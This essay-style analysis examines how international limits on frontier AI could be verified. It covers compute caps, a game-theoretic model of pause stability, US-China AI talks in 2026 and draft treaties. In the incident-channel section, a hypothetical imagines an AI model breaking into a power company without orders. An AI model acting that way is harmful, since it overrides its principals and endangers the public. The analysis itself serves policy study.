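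The nuclear record may also look better than it is, since nobody can count violations that went undetected. AI inspectors would face a harder version of the agency's early problem. A secret nuclear programme needs uranium and large specialised plants, whereas a secret AI project needs chips that companies sell by the million, and the number needed for the same result falls each year.

### Three objections

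Better training methods are the most serious threat to any limit based on computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute. A reply points out that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more. Kaplan's statement also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include one from November that is much stronger than anything it has released, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

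The table shows how large a site a cheater would need to reach each cap in nine and a half months, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It also gives a rough judgement, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's findings, of whether outsiders would notice the site.

| Cap on training, in operations | H100s needed | Chance of finding a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Good, since it is difficult to conceal |
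| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Fair, but poor if the owner conceals it |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Poor |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Very poor |

A cap of 10²⁷ operations would be the easiest to check, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. Lower caps would cover those models, but a cheater could break them at a site much harder to find. Better methods would make this problem worse. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years.

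One answer is to keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model has matched an earlier one with less computing. This keeps the cap up to date but doesn't help inspectors find smaller sites. Another answer is to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Small experiments would escape detection, but many ideas that work in them fail at larger scale, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

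Governments could also limit a measure other than operations, such as "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Better methods lower the loss just as more computing does, so this limit would not go out of date in the way a limit on operations would. But as Kaplan observes, loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, which cannot be done by satellite.

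The second objection is that a thief can copy a trained model without paying to train it, and counting chips can't reveal the copy. The best reply is that models still need chips to run, so inspectors could notice a company or army using a stolen model on a very large scale. They would probably miss a small group using one to design a weapon. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping important models inside closely monitored data centres with strong security. These protections must be in place before a theft, and they can't help with models whose developers have already published them.

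Inspections may also expose secrets, a danger that Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. AI companies are sensitive to this danger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had agreed to the assessment and had reason to trust METR. It would trust an inspector from a rival government much less.

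The same case partly supports the reply, because METR did see the evidence. A company can let trusted people inspect its work if it controls what they pass on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company. Governments might use software for some inspections of each other's laboratories. Scher describes an AI system that reads a laboratory's code and reports only whether the code breaks the rules. Both sides would have to trust that system, and a government told only that no violation was found may not be convinced.

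### How long a pause could last

Even good inspections take time to find a violation, and the time available may shrink. Gan models a pause between two countries to estimate how long both would want to keep it. His inputs are assumptions. Some come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he had no evidence to guide several of the values he gives to success and failure. The model's dates therefore help show how the problem works, but they are not forecasts.

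One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. In a simple version of the model, the follower's catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the ratio of this learning to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 0.132 and *u* is 3.9, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

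Now suppose both countries pause for 36 months but keep installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

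This is how long the leader has to respond, if it can restart as soon as it learns of the breach. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

To see whether the follower would cheat, Gan gives each outcome a value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the leader restarts and both countries are back in the race. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheater, and *w* the response window. The chance of escaping detection is then *e*^(−*mw*), and cheating does not pay if

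3.2*e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than the race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.0556. At that level, monitoring prevents cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than a country gains by choosing the agreement over the race.

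| Cost of monitoring | Shortest window that works | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| As assumed | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | It never starts |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the pause. The model doesn't apply after month 31.8, because the pause is then due to finish before a cheater could catch up. Cooperation also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its programme. If that takes two months, cooperation at the original monitoring cost ends in month 10.9.

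More evenly matched rivals have less time to begin an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader, but with equal computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin in that case unless monitoring cost less than first assumed, and halving the cost would be enough. This is discouraging for the United States and China if their laboratories are close, and it makes cheap monitoring more valuable.

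Deterring a rational cheater is also a much lower standard than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, the chance of catching a breakout in time is only 32 per cent, which is enough in the model because a cheater who is caught loses so much. A government that feared permanent defeat would hardly accept a 68 per cent chance that a breakout would succeed.

The model omits several things that matter in practice. Its inspectors never make a false accusation, and both countries believe every finding, which was far from true in the dispute over Russia's missile. It includes the money and staff needed for monitoring but not the military risk of letting inspectors in. It also leaves out the possibility that a third country is catching up with both of them. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches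 the most advanced level first.

The results also depend heavily on the values given to each outcome, which assume that a race is fairly dangerous but survivable. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe in the original scenario, racing is so dangerous that the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches a cheater. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then works only until month 10.4.

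Some of the omissions suggest remedies. The window shrinks only because the countries keep adding chips, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop it shrinking. Gan finds that a shared commitment to safety research would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes the agreement worth more to both sides.

### Which agreements could be checked soon

Governments could soon check compliance with rules for the largest data centres. They might agree, for example, to declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, admit inspectors, and give notice of any training run using more than 10²⁷ operations. Existing methods would make cheating risky, though not impossible. The agreement would miss many dangerous models, but it would create the limited inspection system that Baker wants in place before governments need a stronger one.

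Checks on where exported chips end up could also begin early, and would need less cooperation between rivals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents them as a way to test tools for later agreements. The checks can reveal that a chip has moved, but officials still have to investigate and act.

A pause covering most frontier models would take years to prepare. Inspectors would need a complete register of new chips, a good estimate of how many older ones were missing, and computers that both governments trusted for repeating training runs. Until then, a government that joined such a pause would rely heavily on its intelligence services and on informants. It might still accept the risk if it thought an unrestrained race was more dangerous.

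Nobody yet has a reliable way to check compliance with a ban on small-scale research or on the private use of a copied model, or with limits on what software may decide inside a weapon. Even without reliable checks, a ban could reduce research, because most scientists and investors avoid breaking the law. Scher guesses that if governments made work on frontier AI a crime, it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The remaining work would matter most if a government were secretly paying for it.

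The parties to any temporary limit would also have to agree on when to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the condition for lifting the limit needs checking too, and that this may require very different methods from checking the limit itself. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily determine whether safety research has advanced far enough. A fixed end date would avoid that dispute, but the limit might end before it was safe to lift it.

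## AI diplomacy in 2026 and the failures already visible in it

Governments did not negotiate a limit on AI in 2026 that inspectors could check. The United States and China agreed to discuss the technology's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Several larger bodies also discussed AI, but none could impose a limit on either country.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred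 name for AI in general, including systems no more capable than people.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" (super intelligence) wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Yet the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference is harmless while the two governments are only promising to talk, but it could matter a lot in a binding text, because a limit on "super intelligence" might apply to every AI system or only to the most powerful ones.

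In May, both governments had also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", a more important phrase. Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the two governments meant different things by it.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House's published summary does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). As of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

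These details affect how informative an alert is. Suppose a Chinese AI model breaks into an American power company, and Washington thinks it equally likely that Beijing ordered the attack or that the model acted without orders. In this example, with invented numbers, Beijing would send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, to avoid retaliation. An alert would then lower the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50 per cent to 33. If alerts had to include computer records that were hard to fake, and Beijing could send a false one after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the probability would fall to 11 per cent.

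Silence is also evidence, and in the original example it raises the probability of a deliberate attack to 75 per cent. That would be dangerous if Beijing had stayed silent because it thought the incident too small to report, or because the company responsible had not yet told anyone. An agreed list of reportable incidents would reduce the first risk, and domestic rules requiring companies to report quickly would reduce the second.

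A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The September summit may help, since the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

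Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has also spoken warmly of the dialogue publicly, calling it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

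The Treasury secretary leads the AI talks for Washington because they grew out of trade negotiations. Officials discussed AI in September during consultations on trade and the economy, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks, and according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, using the trade teams instead has a practical advantage because they meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. The discussions are also likely to lean towards export controls, according to the same analysis. However, a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the work on safety, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

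### An agreement that only one side has described

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

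The narrower of those two versions would allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and let drones spend the day choosing hundreds of targets by themselves, because a person launched the operation. The broader one would require a person to take part in each decision to attack.

Beijing's account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Its omission of military AI is notable because it does record one agreement between the two sides, to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

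No published text records an agreement on AI guardrails. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, but *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Bessent seemed to have a document in mind when he used the phrase "when it says that both sides agree", but he did not identify one. The presidents may have approved a text that neither government has released, or they may have had a friendly conversation that Bessent overstated. Trump's remark that they agreed guardrails were good fits both possibilities.

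Earlier understandings between the two countries were firmer because both governments stated them publicly, so either could quote the other's words back to it. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their published accounts. Both also announced the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. Now, if China deploys weapons that choose their own targets, Washington can cite only Bessent's interview.

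Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but neither government has a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new controls cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

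The United States treats chip export controls and the safety talks separately. China has less reason to separate them, since the controls limit how fast its companies can advance. If the United States later proposes a joint limit on AI, China could demand access to chips first, while the United States would want the limit in place before it relaxed any controls. This would be much like the 1946 dispute over sequencing.

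The controls may also make compliance with a future agreement harder to verify. A register of chips works only if owners declare what they have, and a Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting an offence. When Chinese companies rented computing from foreign data centres, the foreign owners had records of it, but if a company moves the same work onto Chinese-made chips at home, no outsider can see the records.

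Supporters of the controls can answer that a slower rival gives the United States more time to respond to a breakout. They can also argue that pressure makes China willing to negotiate, as the threat of sanctions did before the 2015 pledge. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators instead say Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Both accounts favour the side giving them, but the small number of H200 orders gives the Chinese prediction some support. Orders might also be low because Beijing discourages them.

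### What the other forums can decide

Several larger bodies also deal with AI, most of them founded since 2023.

| Forum | What it can decide | Position of the two leading powers |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts publish assessments but do not prescribe policy | The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026; China voted in favour |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments exchange views, and the co-chairs summarise them | China wants a UN role in governing AI; the United States does not |
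| AI summits, held since 2023 | Voluntary declarations and company pledges | Both signed in 2023 and 2026; the United States refused in 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excluding national defence | The United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed |
| Conferences on responsible military AI | Voluntary principles | Both declined to endorse the declaration of February 2026 |
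| CCW | A binding protocol on autonomous weapons, if no party objects | Both are parties; the legal form is undecided until at least 2028 |
| APEC, the group of Asia-Pacific economies | Voluntary commitments, by consensus | Both are members |

The forums that could bind governments do not cover the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe's convention mainly protects individuals from harmful uses of AI, and the CCW covers only weapons. The UN panel might eventually matter more than its limited powers suggest. Scientific assessments helped governments agree on how far to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a trusted account of what AI systems can do would make it harder for a government to dismiss the risks. But the panel relies on published evidence and on what companies choose to share, and the companies do not release their most advanced models.

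The United States wants to keep the main discussion of AI between itself and China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and will probably discuss AI there.

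China is negotiating with the United States while gathering support elsewhere. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times. In Shenzhen, Xi offered $20 million for cooperation within APEC and for new institutions in areas such as digital technology and clean energy, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

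China and the United States are therefore both forum shopping to some extent. China prefers large bodies where developing countries have many votes, while the United States prefers a setting where it cannot be outvoted. This has done limited harm so far, because there is no strict AI institution yet for a more lenient one to weaken. Bilateral negotiation is also a sensible way to address frontier AI, because no other forum can make the two countries leading its development accept a limit.

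### One institution or many

*Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether a single international institution should govern AI. It finds advantages to both centralized and fragmented governance. A central body can gather enough authority to influence powerful states, and it saves small countries the expense of following many sets of talks. It can also make forum shopping harder.

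But a large institution may be slow to create and hard to change. Cihon and colleagues cite trade negotiations, in which 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. Several smaller bodies can avoid this choice by offering different levels of commitment, and they sometimes learn to divide the work among themselves.

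Cihon and colleagues conclude that how institutions are designed matters more than how many there are. A well-designed central body could do better than scattered ones, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for waiting to create a central body. A universal body founded while the United States rejects global governance would either leave out the leading AI developer or have rules too weak to affect it. Governments would then struggle to replace that body, as the parties to the biological weapons ban have found with theirs.

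Delay also does more harm in AI than it did in trade. A country that waited 91 months for lower tariffs lost some income but could still benefit from them afterwards. A limit on AI delayed that long may come after the systems it was meant to prevent have been built. This is a reason to begin with the two main powers and add members later, provided the first agreement has a procedure for admitting them.

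### Calls to slow down

In the weeks before the September agreement, prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter regulation of AI. Leaders at the AI companies have also discussed pacing, or coordinating how fast they develop more capable models, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits.

Companies racing each other still have a reason to want a common limit, because none falls behind if they all slow down together. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and does little to reduce the danger if they continue. But an agreement among competitors to delay products might break competition law, and it would not bind companies in other countries. The developers therefore need governments to allow a common limit and probably to enforce it.

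The US government has been unwilling to do so. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He spoke of "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly the same month, and Kratsios later rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. The companies' support for pacing may therefore have less effect than it seems to deserve, because the government that regulates most of them does not accept that pacing is needed.

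Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS, using White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the same sentence in Turkish as opposing "globalist" regulation, which would leave room for strict American rules and perhaps for a deal with China alone. The Turkish wording sounds more like Kratsios, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presents the speech as a rejection of global rules. But in both versions Trump went on to oppose anything that would control or stifle the technology, which would rule out any limit on development.

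### A full treaty and its price

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of 2025 shows what a serious limit might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members stopped developing more capable general AI until they could do so safely. The main terms are:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor training runs above 10²².
- Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site.
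- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check.
- Members could respond to a dangerous project, even in a country outside the coalition, with measures that range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force.

The chip limit is low because small groups of chips can do a lot of work if they have enough time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single undeclared group just below the limit would be little use for breaking the cap. A cheater who secretly linked 20 such groups could reach that total in three months. The cap is far below current practice. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times the cap.

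The draft addresses several failures of earlier agreements by including inspections, a response to violations and a plan for countries that stay out. That plan is also its most dangerous part. Members could credibly threaten a small country that was building a forbidden data centre, but attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

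People could keep using existing AI systems, but they would give up whatever better ones might have done for medicine and science, possibly for decades. Companies that had invested in larger data centres would lose much of their value. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They accepted that better training methods could make it less effective, and that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. A year later the methods have improved, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to limit its own development.

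### Which old failures have returned

The causes of failure in the earlier cases can be set beside the position at the end of 2026.

| Cause of failure | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A key government prefers no limit | Visible: Washington opposes measures that would slow development |
| Disputed definitions | Visible: "super intelligence", "incident" and human involvement |
| Weak verification | Visible for military AI; not yet tested for training limits |
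| No agreed response to a breach | Visible: no published consequence for ignoring an alert or breaking the military understanding |
| Deployment before agreement | Visible: armies and companies already depend on AI |
| Disputed sequencing | Possible: chip controls could set off a dispute |
| Forum shopping | Partly visible, with little harm so far |
| One state can block | Visible at the CCW; different in talks between two powers |
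| Unbound third power | Not yet testable, since there is no limit to undercut |

The refusal to accept a limit matters most, as it did in the earlier cases. Vague terms matter less for now and may be useful, because they let officials start meeting before they settle their disagreements. Such terms become dangerous when one government relies on a meaning that the other never accepted.

China's position is harder to judge. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, but this commits China to nothing while Washington refuses any limit. In 1946 the Soviet Union could likewise call for a ban on atomic weapons without having to show whether it would comply. An American offer that required China to open its data centres to inspection would test its position. Until Washington makes one, nobody outside the Chinese leadership can know how China would respond.

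Some of the problems that hurt earlier regimes may be smaller for AI because two countries and a few companies dominate frontier development. An opponent such as Cuba, which helped block the cyber talks in 2017, would not be part of a bilateral negotiation. Washington and Beijing could also regulate most frontier development by supervising perhaps a dozen companies, whereas biological weapons inspectors would have had to cover thousands of laboratories.

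The same concentration makes the talks depend heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem between them "as long as you and I are in charge". Such a relationship may produce quick results, but it gives officials little protection when a leader changes his mind or leaves office. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. The leading Senate Democrat, Charles Schumer, called the three-power summit "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could make a political agreement without it, but his successor could drop the agreement just as easily.

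China and the United States might not stay dominant either. Developers elsewhere can build on models that Chinese and American companies have published, so outsiders could eventually undermine a bilateral agreement, as China's missiles helped to undermine the INF Treaty.

### Would restraint give away the lead?

Opponents of a limit argue that it would weaken the more responsible side. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. On this view, a country that slows down does not make the world safer, because a less scrupulous rival will build the same systems.

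This is a strong argument against stopping alone. If American developers are six months ahead and pause for six months while China continues, they lose the whole lead. The argument is weaker against a joint freeze, which would leave them six months ahead. China would have the most reason to object to a freeze, because it would be accepting second place for as long as the freeze lasted. The remaining argument for American opponents is the risk of cheating. If China kept working in secret at full speed for four months before inspectors noticed, the lead would shrink to two months. That risk is serious, and its size depends on how quickly inspectors would notice, which is also the main unknown in Gan's model of a pause.

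The lead may also be worth less than its defenders assume, as the American atomic monopoly was in 1946. An AI lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could use it to gain a lasting advantage before the follower caught up, and could control the system that provided that advantage. People who expect very rapid progress think the leader may be able to gain such an advantage, but many of them doubt that it could control the system.

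Other critics fear that an agreement would concentrate power. An authority able to stop every unapproved training run would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and what they were used for. Governments could misuse that knowledge to spy on companies or each other. The two leading powers could use safety as a reason to keep everyone else behind, and large companies could welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

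Supporters of limits reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, because the winner might be a single company or government that answers to nobody abroad. They can also reduce this danger by limiting only the largest data centres and sharing the benefits of permitted systems. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 set out a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for help with civilian energy and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Most of the world accepted those terms, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and other members have complained for decades. A country asked to give up frontier AI on similar terms would have good reason to demand the benefits at the start.
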